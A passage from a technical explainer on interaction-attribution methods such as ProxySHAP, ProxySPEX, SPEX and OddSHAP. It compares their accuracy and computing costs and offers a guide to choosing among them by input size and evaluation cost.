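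Thies and colleagues also tried a linear proxy, a regression with a term for every interaction of interest. Where feasible, it was competitive with the trees and sometimes better. Its computing time grows with the fourth power of the number of parts, n, for pairs and the sixth power for triples, so doubling n multiplies the time by 16 for pairs and 64 for triples.

A comparison on captioned photographs, which the ProxySPEX paper lacks, tested ProxySHAP and ProxySPEX against FIxLIP, an existing method that fits a regression to explain CLIP. It used 200 images with 60 to 72 parts each. ProxySHAP gave the best explanations for a given amount of time, as measured by how the output changed when parts were added or deleted in order of importance. ProxySPEX took about ten times as long to compute as the regression, which was still practical with around 2,600 terms to fit.

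Selecting interaction terms helps even when the goal is only to score individual parts. Fumagalli and colleagues varied the number of interactions in OddSHAP's regression while keeping the number of masks at 10,000. On every dataset, the error in the Shapley values at first fell sharply as they added the most influential interactions to a regression that had none. They warn that further terms increase running time and require more masks.

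### Choosing a method

The number of parts, the expected order of the interactions and the cost of an evaluation settle most cases:

- **Up to about 14 parts:** evaluate every mask. There are at most 16,384, and the result contains every interaction of every order. If an evaluation takes a hundredth of a second, 20 parts are possible in about three hours.
- **Pairs, close to the complete input:** test every pair, provided that the outputs are repeatable and about n²/2 evaluations are affordable. In one day on one processor, this allows 318 parts at 1.7 seconds per evaluation and more than 4,000 at a hundredth of a second.
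- **Pairs, averaged over contexts or with noisy outputs:** use random masks and a regression on all pairs, up to a few hundred parts. With triples, the limit is closer to 50.
- **Larger inputs or higher orders, slow evaluations:** use ProxySPEX or ProxySHAP, which work with a few thousand masks but can miss interactions that have no important subsets.
- **Larger inputs or higher orders, fast evaluations:** use SPEX if tens of thousands of evaluations are affordable and isolated interactions of up to five parts are plausible.

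The approaches also work in sequence. A fit to random masks can reduce hundreds of parts to a shortlist of 20, for which testing every pair takes 211 evaluations and testing every triple takes another 1,140. One can check a reported set of d parts on the complete input by evaluating all 2^d combinations of keeping and removing its members, which takes eight evaluations for a triple and 32 for a set of five. For the three backup heads, the output changes only in the evaluation that removes all three.
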